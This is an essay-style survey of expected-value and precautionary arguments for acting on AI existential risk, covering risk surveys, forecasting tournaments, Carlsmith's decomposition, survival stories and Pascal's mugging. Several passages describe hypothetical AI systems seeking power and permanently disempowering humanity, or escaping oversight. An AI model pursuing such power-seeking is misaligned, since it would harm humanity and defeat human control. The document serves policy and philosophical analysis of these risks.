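# Expected-value and precautionary arguments for acting on AI risk

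## The basic argument from probability and stakes

Expected-value and precautionary arguments for acting on AI risk are arguments for spending money, or limiting what developers may build, to prevent an AI catastrophe that may never happen. A catastrophe here means an event that kills a large share of humanity. The worst kind, an existential catastrophe, is human extinction or the permanent loss of humanity's long-term prospects. People in the field use "p(doom)" to mean their own estimate of the probability that AI will cause an existential catastrophe. Many of them fear that developers will build systems more capable than people before anyone knows how to make those systems do what people intend.

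The reasoning is older than the present worry about AI. Shulman and Thornley, in *How Much Should Governments Pay to Prevent Catastrophes?*, also apply it to nuclear war and engineered pandemics, and they name a 2004 book by the American judge Richard Posner as a precedent. The reasoning concerns what a given probability of catastrophe would justify, so someone can accept it and still think that advanced AI will probably turn out fine.

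In its expected-value form the argument has four premises:

1. Advanced AI might cause a catastrophe. If nobody makes any further effort to prevent it, the probability is *p*.
2. The loss would be vast. Call it *L*.
3. Some available action would lower the probability, by an amount *d*.
4. The action costs less than the expected loss it prevents, which is *d* × *L*.

The argument concludes that the action is worth taking. Reaching that conclusion also requires a rule that the better option is the one with the higher expected value. People often shorten the argument to the claim that even a small chance of losing everything justifies a large effort. This version uses only the first two premises and omits the third and fourth, where much of the disagreement lies.

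### Expected value

The expected value of an act is the value of each possible outcome multiplied by its probability, added up. In symbols, for an act *A* with possible outcomes *o*:

EV(*A*) = Σ P(*o* given *A*) × V(*o*)

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Normative Theories of Rational Choice*, which uses the near-synonym "expected utility", illustrates the calculation with a walker deciding whether to take an umbrella. The probability of rain is 0.6. Being dry but encumbered is worth 5 to her, getting wet is worth 0, and walking dry with her hands free is worth 10. Taking the umbrella gives her 5 whatever the weather. Leaving it gives 0.6 × 0 + 0.4 × 10 = 4, so she should take it. If the three values were instead 4, 2 and 8, she would still rank the outcomes in the same order, but taking the umbrella would give 4 and leaving it 4.4, so she should leave it.

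With AI, too, the expected value of an act depends on how much worse a catastrophe would be than the other outcomes, even if everyone agrees that it would be the worst. The formula also uses the probability of each outcome *given the act*, so an estimate of the risk of catastrophe is of very little use to a government without an estimate of what the risk would be if the government intervened.

### Baseline risk and risk reduction

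The baseline risk, *p*, is the probability of catastrophe with no further effort to prevent it. The risk reduction, *d*, is how much a particular action lowers that probability, in percentage points. If *L* is the loss a catastrophe would cause, the expected loss is *p* × *L* without the action and (*p* − *d*) × *L* with it. The action therefore reduces the expected loss by *d* × *L*, since *p* cancels when one is subtracted from the other.

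On this simple calculation, a person who puts the baseline risk at 20% and a person who puts it at 2% should pay the same for an action that both expect to lower the risk by 0.1 percentage points. The baseline still matters because it limits how much risk can be removed, and a large risk may offer more ways to reduce it. But someone who is certain that catastrophe is coming and that nothing can stop it has a *p* of 1 and a *d* of 0, and so has no reason under this argument to spend money on prevention.

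Suppose a catastrophe would kill all 8 billion people in the world, and an action lowers its probability from 5.0% to 4.9%. That reduction of 0.1 percentage points, or 1 in 1,000, saves 8 million lives in expectation (8 billion × 0.001). The 8 million is an average, since the action makes no difference to whether the catastrophe happens in 999 cases out of 1,000 and saves everyone in the remaining case. It also depends on how catastrophe is defined. Shulman and Thornley set their threshold at 5 billion deaths, and if the toll were exactly 5 billion, the same reduction would save 5 million lives in expectation.

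A figure like 0.1 points could come from a thought experiment by Shulman and Thornley. They ask the reader to imagine an enormous set of worlds like ours in 2025, differing only in the things we are uncertain about, and claim that their recommended measures would prevent a global catastrophe within the decade in at least 1 in 1,000 of them. The measures address nuclear war, pandemics and AI together. Nobody has measured this figure, and they offer it as a low bar that seems plausible to them. How demanding the bar is depends on the baseline risk, since 0.1 points is a fiftieth of a 5% risk but half of a 0.2% risk.

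### Two ways of counting the stakes

The 8 million figure counts only people alive now. Bostrom (2026), in *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, calls this the person-affecting perspective and contrasts it with an impersonal one, which also counts future generations whose existence depends on what we choose.

Counting future generations as well as people now alive raises the stakes by many orders of magnitude. In *Existential Risk Prevention as Global Priority* (2013), Bostrom supposed that the Earth stays habitable for another billion years and supports at least a billion people at a time. That leaves room for at least 10^16 human lives of normal length. Using that figure, reducing extinction risk by one millionth of one percentage point is worth 100 million lives. Counting only the 8 billion people now alive, the same reduction is worth 80 lives.

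Bostrom uses a thought experiment from the philosopher Derek Parfit to show where the difference comes from. Parfit compared peace, a nuclear war that kills 99% of humanity, and one that kills 100%. He believed that most people see the bigger gap between peace and the first war, but he thought the gap between the two wars was much bigger, because only the second ends human history. For someone who counts only present people, going from 99% to 100% adds about one percent to the deaths.

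Shulman and Thornley see two problems with basing public policy on the value of future generations' existence. Many people reject the idea that it would be an overwhelming moral loss if future generations never existed. The idea would also justify extreme sacrifices by the living for minuscule reductions in risk, which is more than most of its supporters want. Shulman and Thornley therefore base their case on people alive today and argue that it is strong enough without counting future generations.

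Counting only present people also gives more weight to what they stand to gain from AI. Bostrom (2026) points out that about 170,000 people die every day, and that superintelligence, meaning AI far beyond human ability, might cure much of what kills them. Forgoing it is therefore risky too. The person-affecting view makes the loss in premise 2 smaller, and it can make the cost in premise 4 much larger if the proposed action is delay.

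### Known and unknown odds

All these calculations need a probability, and Knight (1921), in *Risk, Uncertainty, and Profit*, distinguished two situations in which someone might supply one. He reserved "risk" for cases where we know how outcomes are distributed across a group of similar instances, as an insurer knows how many houses burn down in a year. He used "uncertainty" for cases where no such group exists, because the situation is "in a high degree unique". An AI catastrophe belongs in the second category, since there are no past ones to count.

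Knight observed that someone facing a single uncertain decision expresses an opinion as a probability and acts on it much as if the odds were known, and he did not conclude that people should stop doing this. He also remarked that a sensible person hardly ever treats one gamble as wholly isolated, because similar ones will follow and the results partly even out. He made an exception for decisions that stake one's whole fortune or one's life. A gamble with human extinction is the extreme case of that exception, and it weakens one familiar reason for following expected values, that doing so works well over many repetitions.

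Later usage is close to Knight's. Decision theorists call a decision "under risk" when the probabilities are available and "under uncertainty" when they are missing or only partly available. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Risk* (2007) adds that almost all real decisions are made under uncertainty, though treating them as decisions under risk is often a useful simplification. The probabilities in the AI debate are degrees of belief. Bostrom's 2013 paper defines the relevant kind as roughly the confidence that an ideally reasonable observer would have on present evidence. By that definition, even an empty cave is unsafe to enter if you cannot tell whether a lion lives in it. In the AI debate, "risk" usually means a probability of this kind, whether or not anyone could measure it, and it has the same meaning in "baseline risk" and "risk reduction".

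### Comparing lives with money

Premise 4 sets a cost in money against a loss in lives. Regulators have long had to make such comparisons, and their usual tool is the value of a statistical life (VSL), the total a population would pay for small risk reductions that together prevent one expected death. The US Environmental Protection Agency's *Mortality Risk Valuation* gives an example in which a policy would lower the risk of death over the next year by 1 in 100,000 for each of 100,000 people, preventing one expected death. If they would pay an average of $100 each for the policy, the VSL is 100,000 × $100 = $10 million.

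Economists estimate the figure by asking people what they would pay for a little more safety, or by observing what they pay for smoke detectors and how much extra they earn in dangerous jobs. Nobody in the example has put a price on a particular person, and the EPA stresses that the figure is not what anyone would pay to prevent a certain death.

A VSL converts expected lives into a sum of money. In a country of 330 million people, about the population of the United States, reducing the risk of a catastrophe that kills everyone by 0.1 percentage points saves 330,000 expected domestic lives. At $10 million each, that is worth $3.3 trillion, before any discounting for benefits that arrive years later. A reduction of 0.1 points, or 1 in 1,000, is already near the limit of the VSL's intended use, since the EPA describes its regulations as typically lowering people's annual risk of death by up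 to that amount. The amounts people will pay for small reductions are a poor guide to the value of much larger ones. The VSL is also based on what living people would give up for safety, so it leaves out the 10^16 possible lives of the impersonal view.

### The precautionary form

The precautionary argument for acting on AI risk has two premises: AI poses a credible threat of grave or irreversible harm, and we need not wait for proof before taking protective measures. The conclusion is that some such measures are justified now. This argument does not require multiplying probabilities by stakes. Versions differ over how credible the threat must be and whether protective measures are permitted or required.

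The reasoning behind the argument is easiest to see in ordinary safety work. Science sets a high standard of proof for new claims, mainly to avoid false positives, which are reported effects that don't exist. That standard also produces more false negatives, which are real effects that go unrecognised. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives the example of an aircraft engine that may have a serious defect. Delaying the flight and finding the engine sound is a much better mistake than flying with an engine that fails. The same entry considers a chemical whose safety tests give grounds for suspicion but no proof. A regulator can have good reason to act on that suspicion even though the evidence is too weak for a textbook.

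The precautionary form of the argument uses a threshold of credibility instead of multiplying probability by stakes. A 2% chance and a 20% chance of disaster may both meet the threshold, in which case the argument applies equally to both. This is convenient where nobody trusts the probability estimates, but the argument alone does not settle whether a government should spend a million dollars or a trillion. In practice people mix the two forms. They may cite a 1% chance of catastrophe to show that the threat deserves to be taken seriously, without multiplying it by the stakes.

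### Where the argument can fail

Premise 1 fails if the probability is negligible, or if the published estimates reflect little more than the temperament of the people who gave them. Surveys, forecasts and the dispute over who bears the burden of proof all bear on this premise. If *p* is minute and the product is large only because *L* is, critics say the argument is a case of Pascal's mugging, in which a tiny chance of an enormous payoff seems to compel an absurd choice.

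No forecast can settle premise 2, because how much future lives count is a moral question, but facts still affect the answer. According to Harris's *Summary*, the philosopher David Thorstad argues that if the risks are severe, reducing them is important but not overwhelmingly so, and that the case for reducing them is stronger when the risk is lower.

Premise 3 deserves more attention than it gets. It may be impossible to do useful safety work on a kind of system that nobody has built yet. Actions can also backfire, and Bostrom (2026) warns that a badly executed pause in AI development could do more harm than good. A long record of failed precautions would be evidence against premise 3 even if every estimate of *p* were correct.

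The costs in premise 4 include any benefits the action delays, which may be far larger than the money spent. An action can also pass the test and still be a poor use of money if something else would do more good. Forethought's *Beyond Existential Risk* argues that, even on the impersonal view, many other efforts rival the reduction of existential risk.

The argument also depends on expected utility as its rule of choice. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Normative Theories of Rational Choice* (2022) lists four challenges to that rule: infinite or unbounded value, goods that no common scale can measure, imprecise probabilities, and risk aversion. The AI argument faces all four. Its stakes may have no upper limit, and it weighs survival against money. The evidence may support only wide ranges for its probabilities. And a risk-averse person might pay more than *d* × *L* to avoid the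 worst outcome.

The precautionary form avoids some of these problems but has another. If building advanced AI and refusing to build it both carry a credible threat of grave harm, a rule to avoid such threats cannot help us choose between them.

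## What surveys, forecasts and uncertain arguments say about the probability

Nobody can calculate the baseline risk of an AI catastrophe from past cases, so people have estimated it by polling AI researchers, running forecasting tournaments, and splitting the question into steps that seem easier to judge. The estimates range from less than one in a million to 70%, and much of the debate is about whether they deserve any weight.

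### The researchers' survey and the forecasters' tournament

The most widely quoted survey comes from the research group AI Impacts, which polled 2,778 researchers in October 2023, all of whom had published in leading AI journals and conferences. *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (Grace, Sandkühler and colleagues) reports a median answer of 5% for the probability that future AI advances would cause "human extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment of the human species". When the question named human inability to control advanced AI as the cause, the median was 10%. The second event is a special case of the first and so cannot be more likely, which suggests that wording alone can double the answer.

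The respondents also disagreed widely, which the medians don't show. Kauk (2026), in *Large language models put existential risk from artificial intelligence at 10%*, re-examined the 1,321 answers to the general question and found that the middle 90% of them ran from 0% to 70%, with a mean of 16.2%. Someone who thought every respondent equally likely to be right would use the mean rather than the median, because an expected-value calculation averages over the possible probabilities. The answers of the most worried respondents raise that mean considerably.

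AI Impacts invited about 20,000 researchers, and roughly one in seven took part. Thomas Dietterich, a former president of the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence, refused. He told Scientific American, in *AI Survey Exaggerates Apocalyptic Risks*, that many of the questions came from an "AI-doomer" perspective. Katja Grace, who leads the survey, argues in AI Impacts' *FAQ* that misunderstandings have led people to underestimate how robust it is, and her team checked for bias in who took part. Such checks can show whether academics replied more often than people in industry, but they are much less useful for showing whether worried researchers replied more often than unworried ones, because nobody knows what those who didn't reply think.

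A forecasting tournament gives people more time than a survey does, and a reason to think hard. The Forecasting Research Institute ran the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament from June to October 2022. Hadshar, who wrote up the results with the institute, describes four stages in which 169 forecasters made and debated predictions. Some were specialists in AI or other risks, and others were "superforecasters", people with outstanding records in earlier forecasting contests. The superforecasters' median probability that AI would cause human extinction by 2100 was 0.38%, and the AI experts' was 3%. The middle half of the AI experts' estimates ran from 0.25% to 12%, and three quarters of the superforecasters gave 1% or less.

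Months of argument, with money offered for persuading others, changed few minds. The Forecasting Research Institute later brought sceptical and worried forecasters together to try again. *Results from an adversarial collaboration on AI risk* reports that the two groups stayed about 20 percentage points apart on existential catastrophe. Answering one of the most promising short-term questions they found would narrow the gap by about one point. The groups were much closer on a broader question about the next thousand years. The sceptics gave a 30% chance, and the worried group 40%, that AI would cause extinction, a major fall in population or very low wellbeing. Part of the original dispute was therefore about how soon the harm would come and how bad it would have to be to count.

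There are reasons to discount the forecasts of both groups in the tournament. About 42% of the experts had attended meetups of effective altruism, a movement in which worry about AI is common, compared with 9% of the superforecasters. The superforecasters underestimated how fast AI would improve. In 2022 they gave AI a 2.3% chance of reaching gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad by 2025, while the experts gave it 8.6%. AI reached that standard in July 2025. But a forecaster can underestimate the speed of progress and still be right about how dangerous fast progress would be.

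### Forecasts from 2025 and 2026

The institute now runs a standing panel of AI scientists, industry figures, economists and superforecasters, the Longitudinal Expert AI Panel (LEAP). The Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* (2026) gives the panel's forecasts from May and June 2026 for a catastrophe directly caused by AI. To count, the catastrophe had to kill over a tenth of the world's population within five years. Panellists answered separately for a world in which AI is still only a capable assistant in 2030 and a world in which it matches or surpasses the best humans at both mental and physical tasks. The experts' medians were:

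| AI progress by 2030 | Catastrophe by 2030 | By 2050 | By 2100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Slow | 0.08% | 1% | 2% |
| Rapid | 1% | 5% | 10% |

Both optimists and pessimists on the panel thought faster progress was more dangerous because it leaves governments and society less time to adapt. Some expected smaller disasters to prompt protective laws before anything killed a tenth of humanity. The median expert attributed about two thirds of all catastrophic risk this century to AI in the rapid-progress scenario, compared with about 30% in the slow-progress scenario.

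To turn the table into a single probability, we would need to know how likely each world is. An earlier LEAP question did not measure this. The Forecasting Research Institute asked panellists what share of the panel would eventually choose "rapid progress" as the best description of 2030, and the typical answer was 23%. The institute first presented this as the probability of rapid progress, but it is a forecast of the panel's opinion. Someone who is sure that 23% of the panel will choose that label expects it to be a minority opinion. Readers explained the mistake in comments on *Introducing LEAP*, and the institute revised its text.

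Some of the panel's forecasts about AI progress already look slow. In a survey that closed in May 2026, the median expert expected AI to reach an 80% success rate on 3.4-hour software tasks by the end of 2026 and on eight-hour tasks by 2030. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) notes that one model had reached 3 hours and 6 minutes before the survey closed. This is some reason to give the bottom row of the table more weight than the panel might.

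In *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel*, Murphy, Rosenberg and colleagues (2025) found that disagreement between experts accounts for only about half of the variation in the panel's forecasts. The other half is each expert's own uncertainty, which would remain even if they all agreed on a central estimate.

Forecasts also depend heavily on who is answering. In February 2026, 59 attendees of a summit for leading figures in AI safety gave a median of 25% for extinction or permanent disempowerment before 2100. One commenter on *Survey of AI safety leaders on x-risk, AGI timelines* complained of an echo chamber, since the organisers had invited people partly for their views and told them to read memos by central figures before polling them. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026) reports a mean of 50.5% among people who had chosen to attend a talk about AI risk at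 Harvard. They answered a question adapted from the AI Impacts survey before the talk began.

Language models closely agree with one another when asked the same question. Kauk asked 241 of them and got a median of 10%, with the middle 90% between 3.5% and 15.8%. This agreement adds almost no evidence, because all the models learned from text that includes the human estimates, and 18% of their explanations referred to surveys, experts or forecasters.

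Other studies appear to measure the same thing but do not. In *Prioritizing Risks from AI*, 272 experts gave more than a 10% chance of a "catastrophic" outcome within five years for 18 of 24 kinds of AI risk. A million deaths would count as catastrophic, but so would $100 billion in financial losses, which is far below the threshold used in this report. Open-ended questions can have the opposite effect and make researchers seem to assign a lower probability than they do. For *Are AI researchers concerned about the existential threat of AI?*, the UCL Centre for Responsible Innovation asked over 4,000 researchers what worried them most about AI and concluded that it was not the existential threat. But a researcher could put the chance of extinction at 5% and still worry most about a harm that is already happening.

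In September 2026, individual estimates reached a much larger audience. Axios' *AI's extinction debate breaks containment* (2026) reports that a resignation post by Jacob Coxon, a researcher at the AI company Anthropic, drew more than 110 million views. Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science at Anthropic, backed Coxon and put the chance of AI killing everyone within a decade at over 10%. *Will AI kill us all—or just make mathematicians obsolete?* (2026) lists two higher estimates. Geoffrey Irving, formerly of OpenAI and Google DeepMind, said about 50%, with no time limit. Marcus Williams of OpenAI reportedly said 70% within three years if there is no regulation or coordinated slowdown.

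These three figures are hard to compare because they have different time limits and assumptions. Williams's comes closest to a baseline risk, because he set aside the main things governments and companies might do to lower it. Most p(doom) estimates instead include whatever prevention the person expects. Someone who says 5% may believe the risk would be 20% if nobody tried to prevent it, and would then have a much stronger reason to support prevention than a reader would infer from the 5% alone.

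### Whether the numbers can guide policy

Shendruk (2026), in *Stop trusting the extinction math*, objects that Hubinger's 10% estimate sounds scientific but has no data behind it. Two computer scientists, Narayanan and Kapoor (2024), make the fullest version of this objection in *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy*. They object to governments restricting what people may do based on a number nobody can justify to the people those restrictions burden, though they accept forecasting AI risk as an academic exercise.

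Narayanan and Kapoor argue that a forecaster can justify a probability in only a few ways, and that none of them works for AI. One way is to use a reference class, a set of similar past cases, as insurers do. The candidates for AI include animal extinctions and the industrial revolution, but Narayanan and Kapoor think we can learn nothing from either about losing control of a superintelligent machine. Another way is to deduce the probability from a theory. Astronomers can estimate the risk of a giant asteroid impact, though nobody has observed one, because they know how the frequency of impacts falls as size increases. There is no such theory for technological progress and politics.

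That leaves judgement, which we might trust if the forecaster had a good record. Narayanan and Kapoor respond by calculating how many forecasts it would take to find out which of two hypothetical forecasters is better. Both know the true probability of every event they are asked about, and those probabilities are spread evenly between 0 and 1. One always reports the true probability, while the other never goes below 1%, even when the truth is one in a million.

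Under logarithmic scoring, a forecaster's score is the logarithm of the probability they gave to what happened. The two forecasters differ on only 1 event in 100, and on those events the honest one scores about 0.01 higher on average. That is an advantage of about 0.0001 per forecast across all events, while individual scores vary by about 0.3 through luck. Each forecaster would need to make on the order of a hundred million forecasts for the honest one to have a 95% chance of being ahead. Under the Brier score, which is based on squared errors, each would need about a trillion.

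A good record on elections or wars cannot tell us whether someone's 1% should have been one in a million. Under logarithmic scoring, the number of forecasts needed to detect this kind of overestimate grows with the fourth power of one over the lowest probability a forecaster gives. For someone who never went below 10%, it would be about ten thousand, which is still more than most people will ever make. Underestimates are hard to detect too. Narayanan and Kapoor point out that logarithmic scoring gives an infinite penalty to anyone who says 0% about something that then happens, which encourages forecasters to err on the high side. But the penalty applies only if the event happens. If someone says one in a million about 5,000 events whose true probability is one in ten thousand, more likely than not none of them will happen.

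Narayanan and Kapoor also suspect that the published figures are too high, because people who believe AI will transform the world are more likely to become AI researchers, and people who worry about extinction are more likely to forecast it. They think that a high p(doom) has also become a way to show commitment in AI safety circles. In a footnote, they accept that there are also reasons forecasters might underestimate the risk. They find those reasons less persuasive and set them aside because people use the high estimates to justify restrictions. This is a claim about the burden of proof, which is the subject of their later work.

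Forecasters have replied that plenty of serious dangers lack a clear reference class. Nuclear weapons have been used in only one war, yet governments still have to judge whether a given war might turn nuclear. Numbers also let people see when opinion is shifting. On December 11, 2021, the forecasting site Metaculus opened a question on whether Russia would invade Ukraine before 2023. The combined forecast rose from 34% by December 15 to 45% by late January and 70% on February 11, when some commentators were still writing that Russia would not invade. Russia invaded on February 24. This is decent evidence that forecasting works for unusual political events, but weaker evidence that it works for AI, because the forecasters could watch troops gathering at a border and compare the situation with past wars.

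The forecasters are more persuasive when they argue that calling a risk "negligible" is also an estimate, but one that nobody can check. Narayanan and Kapoor want governments to reject restrictions on AI development, which they say are unnecessary and likely to increase existential risk. A commenter on their essay asked how they could know that if nobody can estimate the risk. They also recommend policies that would be worthwhile even if the risk were negligible, and the same commenter asked why policies should not also have to be worthwhile if the risk is high. I find no answer to this in the argument about forecasting skill, which supports a low estimate no more than a high one.

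Another reader pointed out that the value of prevention depends on what would happen without it, which is hard to define for AI. For asteroids it is easy, because they arrive whatever people do. For climate change, economists can imagine a world that makes no special effort to cut emissions. But work on AI safety overlaps with the ordinary work of making a product that does what its customers want, so it is unclear what "no further effort" would mean. This is a real difficulty, though it affects the baseline more than the risk reduction. A government deciding whether to fund a particular safety programme can compare the world with and without that programme, and does not need to imagine a world in which nobody works on safety.

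### When the argument behind an estimate may be wrong

Ord, Hillerbrand and Sandberg, in *Probing the Improbable* (2010), worked out what doubts about an argument should do to the probability it yields. When experts calculate that a disaster has a one-in-a-billion chance, they have really calculated its chance *if their argument is sound*. The underlying theory might be false, the model might leave something out, or somebody might have made a slip in the arithmetic. Let *X* be the disaster and *A* the claim that the argument is sound. Then:

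P(*X*) = P(*X* given *A*) × P(*A*) + P(*X* given not *A*) × P(not *A*)

Their test case was the Large Hadron Collider, a particle accelerator. Before it started up, some people feared that its collisions might create a black hole that would swallow the Earth, and physicists produced detailed arguments that this would not happen. Suppose those arguments put the risk at one in a billion, but there is a one-in-a-thousand chance that they contain a serious flaw, and the risk is one in a thousand if they do. The possibility of a flaw then contributes a risk of one in a million, a thousand times the physicists' figure. Making the original calculation more precise would not reduce that risk. A second argument that does not share the weaknesses of the first would help, and the physicists had several. One was that cosmic rays have been causing similar collisions for billions of years without destroying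 the stars they hit.

Suppose a sceptic argues that the risk of an AI catastrophe is one in a million. If there is a 5% chance that the argument is flawed, and the risk would be 5% in that case, the total risk is 0.95 × 0.000001 + 0.05 × 0.05, or about 0.25%. That is about 2,500 times the sceptic's estimate, and nearly all of it comes from the chance that the argument is flawed.

The second 5%, the risk if the argument for safety is wrong, is the weak point. Finding a flaw in that argument only returns us to what we would have believed without it, and does not show that there is any danger. If we would have put the risk at one in ten thousand, the total comes to about six in a million, and the sceptic has little to worry about. Narayanan and Kapoor also object that no model can estimate the probability that it is itself wrong, or the risk in that case, so anyone who follows this advice ends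 up guessing. They are right, but a sceptic who leaves out the second term is also guessing, because omitting it treats it as zero.

The same doubt also lowers very high estimates. If a pessimist is 90% sure of catastrophe, but accepts the same 5% chance that the argument is flawed and the same 5% risk if it is, the estimate falls to 0.95 × 0.9 + 0.05 × 0.05, or about 86%. This is a much smaller proportional change than the sceptic's but a larger one in percentage points, a fall of more than 4 compared with a rise of 0.25. Each person's estimate moves towards the figure they would fall back on if their argument failed, and it moves further when they have more reason to doubt the argument. A pessimist whose case rests on a long chain of speculation might have to put the chance of a flaw at 50%, which would lower the estimate from 90% to 47.5%.

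### Estimates built from several steps

Joe Carlsmith, a philosopher, made the best-known attempt to estimate the risk by breaking it down. In *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?*, a report he first circulated in 2021, he set out six claims about what will happen by 2070. He gave each a probability on the assumption that the ones before it are true:

1. It becomes possible and affordable to build AI systems that plan strategically and outperform people at important tasks (65%).
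2. People have strong incentives to build and use them (80%).
3. It is much harder to build such systems so that they do not seek power in unintended ways than to build ones that do but still look attractive to use (40%).
4. Some of these systems do seek power in unintended ways, and cause over a trillion dollars of damage (65%).
5. Their power-seeking ends in the permanent disempowerment of nearly all of humanity (40%).
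6. That disempowerment is an existential catastrophe (95%).

Multiplying the six probabilities gives about 5%, though Carlsmith later raised his estimate to more than 10%. Nobody can judge claims like these to within ten points, and changes of that size greatly affect the product. Lowering every figure by ten points gives 1.6%, while raising the first five by ten points and the last to 100% gives 13%.

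Some critics think that splitting an outcome into stages and multiplying their probabilities produces estimates that are too low. Eliezer Yudkowsky, one of the most pessimistic writers on AI risk, calls this the "multiple-stage fallacy". His example is the American forecaster Nate Silver, who in 2015 divided Donald Trump's path to the Republican nomination into six stages, gave him about an even chance at each, and arrived at 2%. Trump won the nomination. A candidate who has survived five stages is probably much stronger than he looked at the start, so his chance at the sixth should be well above a half. People find it hard to raise their estimates that much, and they are reluctant to call any single step nearly certain. They also tend to overlook other possible routes to the same result.

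The argument on the other side is that people have a well-known weakness for detailed stories. Each added detail makes a story more vivid but less probable, and writing down the steps forces people to notice the drop in probability. Both sides agree that multiplying the conditional probabilities is correct if they are accurate. One way to check them is to break the same question into different steps and see whether the answer changes.

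In *AI Survival Stories*, Cappelen, Goldstein and Hawthorne describe four ways humanity might survive. Scientific obstacles might stop AI from becoming extremely powerful (a technical plateau). Humanity might ban the research (a cultural plateau). Powerful systems might have goals that give them no reason to destroy us (alignment). Or we might reliably detect and disable systems that would destroy us (oversight). To calculate the probability of catastrophe, we estimate the chance that the first story fails, then the chance that each later story fails given that the earlier ones have, and multiply the four.

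If every story has an even chance of failing, the result is about 6%. To get down to 1%, someone would have to give each story roughly a two-in-three chance of coming true even after all the earlier ones had failed, or be about 99% sure of one of them. This gives people who think the risk is obviously tiny some reason to say which story they are relying on. Cappelen and colleagues consider failures of alignment over thousands of years, so their figure should be higher than Carlsmith's, which stops at 2070.

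Dung, in a commentary on their paper, argues that the method tends to exaggerate the risk because the list of survival stories may be incomplete. His example is a world with many superhuman AI systems, some of them hostile to human interests, in which none can seize control because the others would stop it. Adding a catch-all category for "any other way we survive" would not solve the problem, because nobody can estimate the probability of scenarios they have not thought of. Arguments like Carlsmith's tend to understate the risk, because they may miss some of the ways in which AI could destroy us. Dung therefore uses the survival stories to set an upper limit on the risk and the arguments for catastrophe to set a lower one. If someone's lower limit is above their upper limit, at least one of their estimates must be wrong.

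Cappelen and colleagues accept that their figure is an upper limit but doubt that it is far too high. They compare it to guessing whether a friend will come to a party by listing the obvious reasons for staying away, such as illness, a better party or a babysitter who cancels. The friend might stay away for some other reason, but that would be odd. The comparison favours their method, because people have plenty of experience of missed parties and none of a civilisation living through the arrival of superhuman AI. The limits also hold only if the probabilities used to calculate them are right. Someone who is 99.9% sure of a technical plateau can follow the method and arrive at a risk below 0.1%, and any disagreement with that person would then be about how hard it is to build superhuman AI.

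## Whether the argument is a Pascal's mugging

One argument for acting on AI risk is that the stakes are large enough to justify action even if a catastrophe is very unlikely. Critics call this a Pascal's mugging, after Blaise Pascal, the seventeenth-century mathematician who argued that even a small chance of eternal happiness is worth the pleasures a believer gives up. In a Pascal's mugging the reward is enormous but finite, so some of the standard objections to Pascal's argument do not apply.

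### The mugger's offer

In *Pascal's Mugging*, Yudkowsky (2007) imagined a stranger who threatens to use magic powers to simulate and kill 3↑↑↑↑3 people unless given five dollars. One arrow means ordinary exponentiation, so 3↑3 is 27. With two arrows, 3↑↑3 is 3 to the power of 27, or about 7.6 trillion. With three, 3↑↑↑3 is a tower of exponents about 7.6 trillion threes high, and the number in the threat has four arrows.

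The size of the number matters because the payoff can grow much faster than the probability shrinks. On one standard approach, a hypothesis's probability halves with each extra binary digit in its shortest description. Adding an arrow might take ten digits, which would divide the probability by about a thousand but multiply the number of lives by more than anyone could write down.

Yudkowsky wrote that he would sooner question his grasp of rationality than pay the mugger, but he worried about an AI that followed the calculation without any such instinct. He also explained why a familiar answer to Pascal's wager fails here. For every god who rewards believers we can imagine another who punishes them, and it is easy to argue that the two infinite payoffs cancel. The mugger's payoffs are finite, so they would have to cancel exactly, and with this many lives at stake even a minute imbalance would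 outweigh everything else.

Bostrom (2009), in *Pascal's mugging*, retold the story with numbers that are easier to follow. A mugger who has forgotten his gun asks Pascal for his wallet and promises to repay him many times over. Pascal gives him a 1-in-1,000 chance of repaying ten times the money but a much lower chance of repaying 2,000 times, since he doubts the man has that much. The mugger then claims magic powers. Pascal concedes a probability of 1 in 10 quadrillion (10^16) that the man has them and will keep any promise, however extravagant. The wallet is worth one happy day to Pascal, and the mugger offers 1,000 quadrillion (10^18) happy days for it. The expected gain in days is:

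10^−16 × 10^18 − 1 = 99

Pascal hands over the wallet because he gave the same probability *p* to every promise of extra days, so the mugger only had to offer more than 1/*p* days to win. Pascal would have been safe if his probability had kept falling at least as fast as the promises grew, as it did while they were talking about money, or if he had thought there was a limit to how good extra days could be.

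### Fanaticism

Philosophers use the term "fanaticism" for the general principle behind Pascal's choice. Wilkinson's *In defence of fanaticism* defines it as the claim that for any probability ε above zero, however tiny, and any finite value *v*, there is some finite value *V* such that a chance ε of *V*, and nothing otherwise, is better than *v* for certain.

Expected value theory implies fanaticism if value has no upper limit, because a probability ε of gaining *V* has a higher expected value than a certain gain of *v* whenever *V* is greater than *v*/ε. *On Two Arguments for Fanaticism* (Russell 2021) also gives a version of the principle for bad outcomes: for every bad outcome, some tiny chance of an extreme disaster is worse. The argument about AI uses this version when the probability of disaster is tiny.

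It is hard to reject fanaticism without accepting other implausible conclusions. Beckstead and Thomas (2023), in *A paradox for tiny probabilities and enormous values*, imagine that you are dying and God gives you a ticket for one more year of happy life. The devil offers to swap it for a ticket for 10 years that works with probability 0.999. He then offers 100 years with probability 0.999², and keeps making offers that multiply the years by 10 and the probability by 0.999. After 50,000 swaps, you hold a ticket for 10^50,000 years that has less than one chance in 10^21 of working, and you die that night.

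Making all the swaps seems mad, even though each one looks like a good deal. Beckstead and Thomas prove that every theory of how to value gambles must take one of three positions. The first is to accept the final ticket, which is fanaticism. The second is to refuse one of the swaps, which means holding that at some point no increase in the payoff, however large, makes up for a tiny fall in its probability. They call this timidity. The third is to say that each ticket is better than the one before but the last is not better than the first, which means giving up the transitivity of "better than".

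### What it costs to refuse

The simplest way to refuse the mugger is to set an upper limit on value. Suppose 10^10 years of happy life would bring you very close to that limit, and you can choose between two bets on a coin flip. The first gives you 10^10 happy years on heads and an hour of misery on tails. The second gives you 10^80 happy years on heads and an hour and one second of misery on tails. You should take the first, because the second bet's extra happy years add less value than its extra second of misery takes away.

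A ceiling on value also makes the value of what we do depend on events we cannot affect. Beckstead and Thomas point out that, with a ceiling, if enough good things had happened in remote galaxies long ago, lifting hundreds of millions of people out of extreme poverty would achieve almost nothing. Because Yudkowsky's mugger threatens deaths, refusing him requires a limit on how bad things can get, which means that past a certain amount of suffering, more would hardly matter.

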